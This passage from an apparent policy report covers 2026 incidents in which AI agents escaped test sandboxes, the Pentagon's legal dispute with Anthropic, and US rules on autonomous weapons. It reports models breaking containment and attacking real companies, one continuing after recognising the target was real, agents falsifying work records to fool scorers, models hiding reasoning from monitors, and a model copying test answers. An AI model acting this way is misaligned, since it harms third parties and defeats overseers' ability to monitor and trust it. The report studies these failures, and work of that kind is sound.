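Other cases are less well documented. dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* lists Google among the companies that reported hacking by their models. NDTV's *Experts Urge "Immediate Changes" To Prevent Rogue AI* mentions unauthorised access to Australian government sites. Infocom reports that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, got around the limits of a sandbox and copied test answers from a public website. The sandbox was based on a testing framework from Britain's AI Security Institute.

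Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the instructions gave the models a false picture of their situation. This explanation is fairly convincing for the research model, which stopped by itself when it concluded that its target was real. It is less convincing for Mythos 5, which noted early on that publishing the package on the real internet would be an attack, but then decided that its surroundings were staged, partly because the date on the systems was 2026. It is least convincing for Opus 4.7, which eventually recognised in its written reasoning in all four runs that the target was a real company, and continued. Anthropic points out that the newest model behaved best, but warns against drawing conclusions from three uncontrolled cases.

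The known damage appears to have been limited, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*. But in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the METR investigators called the attack a major warning shot, and possibly the last one.

### Why rules for public release miss these cases

The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was a prototype that OpenAI did not plan to release, so a rule requiring a system card at release would not have applied to it. Filters that protect the public also don't help if the developer removes them for its own tests.

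Alan Chan, a researcher at GovAI, raised this problem at a briefing in Washington on 29 September. He said that models inside the companies "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing" and that the companies have not applied internal safeguards to them. He thought that running models with their cyber safeguards off was potentially a factor in some recent incidents. He did not name a specific case, but OpenAI and Anthropic have both confirmed that safeguards were off during their incidents (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). Chan also suspected that the tests companies publish before a release do not represent how they use the model.

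His colleague Sam Manning was concerned that the agents had tried to cover their tracks by altering the records of their own work. METR's findings partly support this. More than 7 per cent of the records it examined contained falsified output, all of it from small experiments. Agents mostly tried to fool the automated scorer and only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. But developers monitor agents through the same kinds of record, so a technique that fools a scorer might one day fool a monitor too.

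A rule for internal deployment would have to let testers turn off some safeguards, because otherwise nobody could measure what a model is capable of. Anthropic concluded that removing safeguards is safe only if the test is properly contained, so a workable rule would also have to cover the test environment. It could require someone to check the isolation before the test starts, monitor the agents while they work and have clear authority to stop them. Some laws now require incident reports, which help others learn from a failure but come too late to contain it.

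### The Critical level and OpenAI's pauses

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers models before release, but fully only at the higher of its two levels of cyber ability. A model is at the lower level, High, if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It is at Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. A High model needs adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and a Critical model also needs them during development.

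In July OpenAI's agents did part of what the Critical level describes when they found unknown flaws and combined them into an attack on a working company, without any person telling them to. The level refers to "many" critical systems, and the incident involved two companies' networks, so it does not settle on its own whether the research model had reached that level. In August OpenAI wrote that its next generation of models, called Astra, might have critical cyber abilities.

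On 20 July the company blocked ExploitGym and at first cut off all outgoing network access from the agents' test environments. By 23 July it had reports that all work with the research model's family had stopped, and it locked away the weights. On 25 July it also stopped all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it. On 29 July it found another version from that family still running and shut it down.

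In August OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release and moved staff to security and alignment work. On 26 August its largest planned training run was still on hold, and Axios reported that the company was delaying the release of Astra. OpenAI now requires software to monitor the written reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol when the model uses tools in reinforcement learning or tests. For Astra-class models, the requirement applies to all tool use.

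OpenAI's August pause is a substantial example of a developer restraining itself. The company says the pause came at significant cost and delayed its research. But it followed a break-in, not a test result that OpenAI had agreed beforehand would stop work, and OpenAI set its own conditions for resuming. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company in late August, and other states' attorneys general asked it to preserve documents.

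In late September OpenAI disclosed another escape and paused training for the second time in three months, as Gioino reported. It had announced the new controls about a month earlier. In August it had said that some research was slowly resuming under those controls while other work still needed upgrades. The second escape could therefore mean that the controls failed or that they were not yet fully in place, and each problem would need a different remedy.

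Anthropic halted its cybersecurity tests on 23 July on less evidence than OpenAI had before either of its pauses. It had found records suggesting that Claude might have reached the internet, but had not yet confirmed any break-in. OpenAI had much stronger evidence on 27 June, when its responders could see agents moving through the network, but it let the test continue.

### The October letter on isolation

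In mid-October, researchers in AI and computer security published an open letter on keeping such models contained. It had more than 200 signatories at first, then 463 from 34 countries, and later 499. Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell signed it. The signatories asked organisations that develop, deploy or test models capable of cyber-attacks to "initially default to air gapping", which means disconnecting the models from outside networks.

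The signatories accept that some models will need more access than this. They want an international body, set up in consultation with governments and a wide range of experts, to write standards for connecting models safely. Developers would have to report containment failures to the body, and the reports would eventually become public. The letter has no legal force, and the White House accord on AI safety that six companies had signed the month before was also voluntary.

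*Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* describes some of the breaches as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices". Yann LeCun, a prominent computer scientist who did not sign it, also called the incidents engineering failures, but he saw no evidence of an existential threat in them. The European Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, replied that the EU's AI Act already provides enough protection. Both responses appear in a Russian news report, *400 учёных потребовали международного надзора за продвинутыми ИИ-моделями* (2026).

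LeCun's objection barely weakens the letter's main request, since disconnecting a test environment makes sense whether the danger is a badly configured network or a model with unwanted tendencies. A harder problem for the request is that OpenAI and Anthropic both intended these tests to be isolated. OpenAI left an indirect route through the package server, and Anthropic did not know that its partner's machines were online. Disconnecting by default would help only if someone verified it, so the request for standards and reports may matter more.

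Isolating a test from the internet may also lead it to underestimate what a model can do in normal use, because agents often need to install software or look things up. An isolated test environment can still have links to the developer's internal systems, where OpenAI's agents did serious damage. A company that sells agents to work on the internet can only keep its tests disconnected temporarily.

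### Staff doubts in November

In late November Business Standard relayed an Axios report that employees at Anthropic and OpenAI feared their most advanced internal models might become too capable to release safely. Some employees thought the companies might have to restrict access to these models. Others questioned whether the companies should keep training more capable models before safety methods improve. The report relies on unnamed sources, so outsiders cannot tell how many employees share these doubts or which models they mean.

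According to the same unnamed sources, some internal models have shown signs of hiding their reasoning or of writing misleading explanations that satisfy human monitors. If this is true, monitoring of written reasoning, which OpenAI has relied on since the repairs it made after July, could miss the behaviour it is meant to catch. In October, according to a separate November article in Business Standard, OpenAI described how it tests its monitoring systems against recorded and simulated incidents, including attempts by agents to evade or disable them. Most such testing still takes place inside the companies that build the models.

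## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on use

Developers also set limits on what customers may do with their models. Several of the largest once banned almost all military work but have dropped most of those bans since 2024.

OpenAI's usage policy prohibited "military and warfare" uses until 10 January 2024, when the company deleted those words. It kept a narrower ban on using its services to harm people or to develop or use weapons. In June 2024 Anthropic began granting selected government agencies exceptions to its policy for work such as analysing foreign intelligence, but it still prohibited weapons, domestic surveillance and malicious hacking. Meta had banned military uses of its Llama models, but in November 2024 it opened them to American defence agencies and their contractors. Google had promised in 2018 not to build weapons, or surveillance tools that violate international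 norms. It removed both promises on 4 February 2025, arguing that democracies should lead in AI. Each company could make these changes alone because companies control their own usage policies, as they do their safety frameworks.

By July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office had awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI agreements worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic kept loosening its terms for the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War. By January 2026 Anthropic allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, and RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that it also allowed weapons development. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action.

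### From the contract to the ban

Judge Rita Lin, who heard one of Anthropic's two lawsuits, set out the history of these two limits in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the department's terms had always included both limits. The department nevertheless gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and recorded no supply-chain concern about the company before March 2026.

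The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its platform for AI tools. It told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all but two. From December, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft clauses with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services, which left Michael less room to make an exception for Anthropic.

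An overseas operation added to the tension. According to RedState, press reports that Anthropic filed in court identified it as the January capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. Michael said an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in the operation when speaking to a software vendor. The record does not show whether the executive doubted Claude's ability to do the work or objected on legal or moral grounds. Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection, and Michael wrote that the existing terms clearly permitted the use. Michael named no step that Anthropic took to stop it. Defence officials still began to ask whether they could depend on Claude.

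Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, since designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk implies that Claude endangers national security, while compelling the company to supply it implies that Claude is essential.

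Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the department and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred anyone doing business with the military from conducting "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

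The supporting paperwork came afterwards. Michael wrote a four-page risk memorandum dated 2 March, and Hegseth signed formal designations under two statutes on 3 March. The next day Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and said they were "very close". On 5 March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

Anthropic estimated that the measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars, and more than a hundred business customers contacted the company with concerns. On 9 March it filed two lawsuits.

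### Two statutes and two courts

Hickey (2026) explained in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* that Anthropic needed two lawsuits because Congress requires challenges under the 2018 statute to go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington. The challenge under the older statute went to Lin's court in California.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
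| Origin | Defence authorisation act for 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose conduct counts | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct that creates the risk | Sabotage, malicious insertion of unwanted functions, or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious insertion of unwanted functions, extraction of data, or other manipulation |
| Ruling | Lin struck down the designation on 27 August 2026 | The D.C. Circuit upheld the designation, two to one, on 25 September 2026 |

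Lin had suspended the California measures in March. In August she held that Congress had written section 3252 to address covert acts such as planting malicious code, and that a company openly insisting on contract terms was not an "adversary". She also found that the department had skipped required steps. Hegseth had to consider less intrusive measures and explain to Congress why they would not work. Lin found no sign that he had done so. The department's regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for banning contractors from all business with Anthropic.

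The department's technical case also changed during the lawsuit. Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. After Anthropic gave undisputed evidence that it could not access a model once the department had installed it, government lawyers argued instead that the company might tamper with a future version before delivery. Lin answered that the department tests each new model and decides when to install it. She also noted that in April the White House had discussed working with Anthropic on its newer Mythos model, which is hard to reconcile with believing the company was a saboteur.

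On the constitutional claims, Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it notice and a chance to respond. She left the department free to choose another supplier.

The appeals court was less sympathetic from the start, refusing on 8 April to suspend the section 4713 designation while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial management of the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

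Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote the majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The ruling depended largely on the meaning of "manipulate", which he read as covering any deliberate control of how a product works. On this reading, Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks. Katsas accepted that the company had "noble intentions" but held that the statute concerns a supplier's actions, whatever its reasons, as myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* reported. He had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusion about the other statute, since only that statute requires an adversary.

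Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had wanted to protect government systems from threats such as foreign sabotage, not from an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes her as writing that, under the majority's reading, a contractor must "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". The Clearinghouse summary says instead that she thought Anthropic met the definition, apparently because it is missing a "not".

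The wording gives some support to both readings. Congress put "maliciously" before only one item in the list, and a person can extract data without malice, which supports Katsas's reading. But "otherwise manipulate" comes at the end of a list that starts with sabotage, which suggests that Congress meant similar conduct. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. The majority's reading could also cover nearly every developer of a frontier model, because nearly all of them train their models to refuse some requests. The other developers are protected mainly by the Secretary's judgement that their refusals do not endanger national security.

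The courts applied different statutes, but they also disagreed about the Constitution. Katsas held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, while Lin held that the government was retaliating against the company for its speech. They differed partly because Lin was also judging Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings, which went far beyond procurement and came with insults about the company's politics. Michael's memorandum offers some support for both rulings, since he wrote that the risk rose when Anthropic insisted on its terms, and again when it became "increasingly hostile" in the press.

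Lin and the majority in Washington also differed over procedure. Lin required notice before the designation because the government had shown no urgency. The majority was satisfied that the department had notified Anthropic promptly and let it contest the decision afterwards.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the same panel or the full court. It argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could apply to every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case, since it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit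 Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). Meanwhile, the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it, but the September ruling does not bar Claude from the rest of the government.

### The department's argument

The department's argument about reliability runs as follows:

1. A commander who plans an operation around a tool must know that it will work when needed.
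2. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks and has firm views about which military uses are acceptable.
3. Nobody can inspect a model closely enough to be sure what it will refuse, and a new version may refuse more than the last.
4. A commander therefore cannot fully rely on Claude.

Katsas accepted this reasoning and thought the department could reasonably worry that a "critical defense system" supported by Claude might "fail to engage". He pointed out that Claude had already refused tasks for government users. Lin described one such case from 2025, when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked to fix the problem once it heard of it, and she found no sign of malice.

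The first premise is hard to dispute, and the third is stronger than Lin allowed. She relied on the department's tests to catch unwanted changes, but tests can miss an unexpected refusal just as they can miss a dangerous ability. However, the third premise applies to every supplier. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so only the second premise is specific to Anthropic. That premise shows that the company disagreed with its customer, but it is weak evidence that the company would secretly alter a model it had offered on open terms.

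The department also argued that Congress, the courts and the president decide what the military may do, and that voters can remove elected officials but not the head of an AI company. On this view, a supplier that forbids something the law allows puts its own judgement above the government's. Hegseth called this an attempt "to seize veto power". Michael said that at a December meeting, Anthropic had proposed that the department call it in real time to request exceptions to its limits. An officer who had to call a company for permission during an operation would have good reason to complain. Lin found no other evidence that Anthropic wanted a role in operations.

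Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, made the point more moderately for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the department in court. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objected to a vital supplier keeping control over lawful uses. That is a good reason for the department to buy from someone else, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch, but it is a much weaker reason to order the Treasury and the housing finance regulator to stop using Claude, or to tell contractors that they may not deal with Anthropic at all.

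### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons also concerned reliability. Models sometimes act against their developers' intentions, the risk grows when they have little supervision, and a targeting mistake can kill someone. Amodei told the department that the company did not consider Claude safe for this use, given how it had been trained and tested. He said he was describing how the models fail and was not second-guessing the department's operational expertise. He concluded that people should keep control of lethal decisions for now.

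Claude Opus 4.7 knowingly continued a break-in during testing, which supports the first step. But nobody was testing Claude as a weapon, and Lin's account of the evidence includes no error rate for targeting. The department could reasonably ask for one or run its own tests of the model. If later models proved more reliable than soldiers at telling combatants from civilians, this objection would be much weaker.

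Anthropic's objection to surveillance would remain even if models improved. It argued that AI makes new kinds of surveillance possible and that existing law "was not written to address" them. For example, an agency might lawfully obtain many separate records about a person, such as purchases and movements. When people had to read such records, the time this took limited how many citizens anyone could watch. A model can combine the records of millions. Each step might be lawful while the result invades the privacy that the law was meant to protect, so a promise to stay within the law would not be enough to protect that privacy. Amodei also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

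In the long term, Congress should update the law if it is out of date, but that does not oblige a company to supply the tool in the meantime. Anthropic was also claiming less power than a legislature has, since it could only withhold its own product. It is harder to decide what counts as "mass" surveillance. An intelligence agency searching a large database for one suspect may handle data about many innocent people, and the two sides could disagree in good faith about whether the clause covers that.

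The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that the department had no interest in mass surveillance or in weapons without human involvement, according to WFMD. If so, the two sides disagreed more about who could set limits than about any planned use, which helps explain why months of redrafting failed. By accepting even a limit it never expected to reach, the department would have conceded that a supplier could set one. Anthropic could not treat a spokesman's statement as a substitute for a contract clause, because a later Secretary could reverse the department's position.

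### The terms OpenAI accepted

Hegseth had told Anthropic that other suppliers raised no such concerns. xAI accepted the "all lawful uses" standard for classified work in February. OpenAI announced an agreement for classified networks within hours of the ban on Anthropic. It said that it too had limits, and that its models were not to carry out mass domestic surveillance, direct autonomous weapons or automatically make high-stakes decisions about people.

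The contract wording OpenAI published was looser than this list. It allowed all lawful purposes and barred the AI from independently controlling autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The main policy on such weapons, Directive 3000.09, is the department's own, so the department could relax the limit by rewriting the directive. Anthropic's clause would have stayed the same unless both sides agreed to change it. After criticism, OpenAI announced in March that it had added wording against deliberate domestic surveillance of Americans.

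OpenAI relied more on technology than on wording. It said its models would run only in the cloud, not on board weapons, that it would operate its own safety software, and that employees with security clearances would stay involved. These measures could stop some forbidden requests as they happen. However, a model in a distant data centre can still choose a target and send the coordinates to a weapon. An employee who notices a breach on a classified network may be able to complain inside the company or the government, but cannot lawfully tell the public. Outsiders cannot check whether the safety software blocks what OpenAI says it should.

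In a memo to staff that the press later published, Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater". He was writing about a rival on the day Anthropic lost its largest government customer, and Anthropic had even less technical control than OpenAI. A monitoring program scored prompts to the department's version of Claude for risk, but it could not block anything, and Anthropic could not see the scores. OpenAI therefore seems to have accepted weaker wording in return for stronger technical control, if that control works as described.

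This control carries a legal risk, because a supplier that runs software to block certain military requests is shaping how its product works, and that could count as manipulation under the majority's reading in Washington. OpenAI avoided the designation because the department was content with its terms, but that may change. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

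### What a supplier's contract can do

Neither side can rewrite a contract alone, which is an advantage over the company policies in earlier sections. A department must renegotiate or breach the contract to escape a limit it has agreed to. The supplier can sue or refuse to renew, and officials who want to respect the limit can point to a signed document. Even the failed negotiation had some value, because it made the department state openly that it wanted no limits beyond the law.

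Enforcement is much harder. Lin described Anthropic's restrictions as "a purely contractual limit", because the company could not see the department's prompts or shut off a model it had delivered. Anthropic would have to learn of a breach from a contractor, a leak or the department itself. By then, someone might have been killed or a database completed. A lawsuit could not undo that, and much of the evidence would probably be secret.

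Refusals trained into the model are the natural supplement, since they stay with it on a classified network and work without monitoring. The two courts described Anthropic's ability to enforce its terms in nearly opposite ways. Lin wrote that the company could not enforce them technologically, while Katsas thought it "willing and able" to do so through training. Both can be right, because Anthropic trains a model before delivery but loses control of it afterwards. However, users can get around trained refusals, which can also block permitted tasks by mistake. The department can also reject a model that refuses too much, and a September court ruling treats such training as grounds for exclusion.

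A supplier's bargaining power matters more than the wording of its contract. Anthropic could refuse the department's terms because its models were among the best available and most of its revenue came from other customers. A smaller company that depended on defence work would find that very difficult, especially after seeing the consequences for Anthropic. Anthropic kept its product out of uses it thought unsafe, but the department could still turn to suppliers that had accepted its terms.

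## Military rules for autonomous weapons and AI

The limit on autonomous weapons in OpenAI's contract depends largely on Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in November 2012. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023.

The directive sets out how officials must design, test and approve autonomous weapons. It "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to a statement made at its release and reported by Breaking Defense. The 2023 revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24 and added ethical principles, a flowchart and a working group to advise on reviews, but Breaking Defense found no major new limits in it.

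### One weapon, from proposal to use

Suppose the US Army proposes a drone that circles over a battlefield, looks for one model of enemy tank and attacks any it finds. An operator chooses the area and launches the drone but does not approve each attack.

Officials first have to classify the drone. A weapon is semi-autonomous if it engages only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A particular formation of tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not, so this drone is autonomous. If the operator had selected one formation and the drone only had to find its way there, it would be semi-autonomous. The same aircraft could fall into either class, depending on its software and how the army intends to use it.

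Autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials unless they are exempt. One exemption covers weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles or drones by firing at objects such as incoming missiles, as long as an operator supervises them and can step in. Another covers weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects. Semi-autonomous weapons don't need senior approval. The army's drone searches for targets, so it needs approval twice.

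The first review comes before formal development. The under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all agree. They check that commanders and operators will be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". They also check that the drone will finish its attack within the time and area the operator intended, and will otherwise break off or ask for instructions. The army must have a plan for testing, and lawyers must have completed a preliminary review.

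Testers then try the drone in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, for instance by using decoys. They must show that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves unexpectedly. The directive requires the chance and consequences of unintended attacks to be at "acceptable levels" while the weapon still does its job. It gives no maximum error rate and leaves officials to set minimum standards of reliability.

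The second review comes before the army puts the drone into use, and the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research. The reviewers now want test results, trained operators and clear controls for switching the system off, rather than just plans. A full legal review must also find the drone consistent with the law of war, which requires attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians. The army cannot use the drone if the reviewers refuse. If the army later makes a substantial change to the drone's algorithms, targets or surroundings, such as moving it from open desert to a city, the drone must go through both reviews again.

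The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews in cases of "urgent military need" if any of the senior reviewers requests it. The directive doesn't define urgency or limit how long a waiver lasts. However, the waiver clause covers only the senior review, and the general duties to test weapons and check their legality appear elsewhere in the directive. Congress included a section on notification of these waivers in its defence act for 2026 (AGORA, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*), so lawmakers should hear of them.

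### What "appropriate" leaves open

The directive's glossary does not define "appropriate levels of human judgment". The phrase does not require a person to approve each attack. An officer who chooses the place, the time and the type of target, and understands how the drone behaves, may already have exercised enough judgment.

There are good reasons for a flexible standard. The crew of a ship under attack by dozens of missiles cannot approve every shot in time. Choosing where and when to attack settles nearly every moral question in an empty desert, but much less in a town, where a civilian lorry may look like a military one and people move after the launch. The standard uses the same phrase for both situations, and the officials who decide what is "appropriate" work for the department that wants the weapon.

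Compared with what researchers have asked of AI companies, the directive includes a duty to hold back, since nobody may field the drone without approval, but it has no outside testers. Every member of the working group that supports the reviews must be a federal employee or on active military duty. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) accepted that the department was serious about having a process but called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks.

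The Pentagon publishes its rules for autonomous weapons, but outsiders cannot see how it applies them. Asked about specific weapons, a Pentagon spokesperson replied, "We cannot comment", according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Little had changed by June 2026, when DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) described the department as "largely unforthcoming". The public therefore does not know how many weapons the reviewers have approved or whether they have ever refused one. Some secrecy is reasonable, because an enemy who knew how a weapon chose its targets could fool it, but the department could publish the number of approvals, refusals and waivers without helping an enemy much.

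### From Biden's memorandum to Trump's

Besides the directive on weapons, two presidents have issued broader instructions on AI in national security. Biden (2024), in *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, wanted agencies to adopt AI quickly while protecting human rights, privacy and safety. He made the AI Safety Institute, part of a civilian standards body, the main contact for developers who volunteered their models for safety tests.

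A framework that accompanied Biden's memorandum listed prohibited uses of AI. Agencies could not use AI to track people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights, or to remove human control from the steps critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. They also could not use it to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and oversight by trained staff. Researchers had requested limits set in advance, as these were, but the government could also withdraw them.

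On 5 June 2026, President Trump rescinded Biden's memorandum "and associated guidance", which almost certainly includes the framework. The memorandum that replaced it, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), has no comparable list of prohibitions in its published text. It forbids agencies to use AI for censorship, ideological bias or "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". But a ban on unlawful surveillance adds little to existing law, and Anthropic had objected that the law was out of date. Trump also ordered a new policy on AI in national security systems and a classified annex, both within 90 days. Either may restore some of the old prohibitions, but the public cannot read the annex.

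Nguyen and Horowitz, both former officials, assessed the change in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Michael Horowitz used to direct the Pentagon office that receives requests for senior review under the directive. He found more continuity than change, because both presidents wanted faster adoption and both held human commanders responsible for what AI does. He was less sure that anyone would trust this White House to carry out the policy. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, dismissed the promises on rights and privacy as "lip service" in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). Rocco, in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, welcomed the updated policies and the plans to hire technical experts.

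Under Biden, a civilian institute led voluntary tests of AI systems. Trump gave defence and intelligence agencies the job of writing test methods for the systems they use. Vinh Nguyen, who was the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, expects those agencies to make testing a condition of contracts. Compulsory tests are stronger than voluntary ones, but the civilian institute tested for dangers to the public, while a military customer mainly wants to know whether the product works. The testers will also belong to the organisation that is in a hurry to use it.

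Trump's main addition is a set of rules about suppliers, which Nguyen linked to the dispute with Anthropic. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, they must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year.

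Trump also ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before. Yearly reviews could keep the rules up to date with the technology, but they also give officials a chance each year to loosen them. The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* urged the Pentagon to tighten its definitions because people use terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised" interchangeably. No public report shows that the Pentagon has issued the update since, so the 2023 version appears to remain in force.

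### Speed, and the offices that check

In January 2026, five months before Trump's memorandum, Hegseth wrote in the Pentagon's AI strategy that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment. He wanted new commercial models in military use within 30 days of their public release, and he created a board that could waive requirements not set by statute. The strategy also contained the "any lawful use" order that led to the break with Anthropic. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the order implied that the department would reassess its earlier restraints.

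Meanwhile, Hegseth had weakened some of the offices that would catch mistakes. In May 2025 he cut the staff of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation roughly in half, to 46 people, arguing that the office duplicated work done elsewhere. Under Directive 3000.09, this office sets realistic test standards for autonomous weapons and judges whether the weapons it oversees meet them. Earlier that year, American newspapers reported that the department was moving to close its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which studies how strikes harm civilians and how to prevent that harm. Congress had required the centre by law, so the department could shrink it more easily than abolish it.

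Demand for reviews is likely to grow. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth created Project Agincourt to prepare an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027, and the army aims to speed up the fielding of autonomous artillery and combat vehicles by the 2028 fiscal year, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The project's leaders have since set near-term deadlines, according to Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). The command would need a Senate-confirmed commander and perhaps new legislation for its budget powers.

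A memorandum that Hegseth signed on 28 September sets out faster approval for counter-drone weapons, many of which would probably qualify for the directive's defensive exemptions. Lawyers should finish their reviews within 10 days of receiving the information they need. A service may not repeat another's safety review for the same system and use unless something material has changed. An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The department issued a corrected copy in November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

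Much of this is sensible, since soldiers die during paperwork delays and two services gain little by testing the same jammer twice. But if officials must give a signed explanation only when they refuse, those with doubts will find it easier to approve.

### Lavender and the 20-second check

The best-known account of human judgment under pressure is an investigation that the journalist Yuval Abraham published in April 2024 in *+972 Magazine* and its Hebrew partner, *Local Call*. He interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza. They described a system called Lavender, which scored Gaza residents on how closely they resembled known members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. They said it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants early in the war.

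Officers still had to approve each target. One said that he spent about 20 seconds on each and mostly checked that the target was a man. At that speed, one officer could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. The officers said that the army had approved wide use of the system after staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found about 90 per cent correct. If the sample was representative, Lavender had wrongly marked some 3,700 people. The army did not attack everyone on the list, so this figure is not a count of people killed.

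The two figures are worse when taken together. Checking a target's sex catches the machine's mistake only when it has marked a woman. It cannot reveal that a man on the list is a police officer or has the same name as a militant. A person was involved in every decision but, on this account, could hardly have corrected the most serious errors.

The Israeli military denied the central claims. It said it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict who is one, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must examine every target independently. The sources are anonymous and spoke to one journalist. *The Guardian* also published their testimony, but it received that testimony from Abraham, so its report is not separate confirmation. Nobody outside the military has seen the sample or knows how the checkers defined an error.

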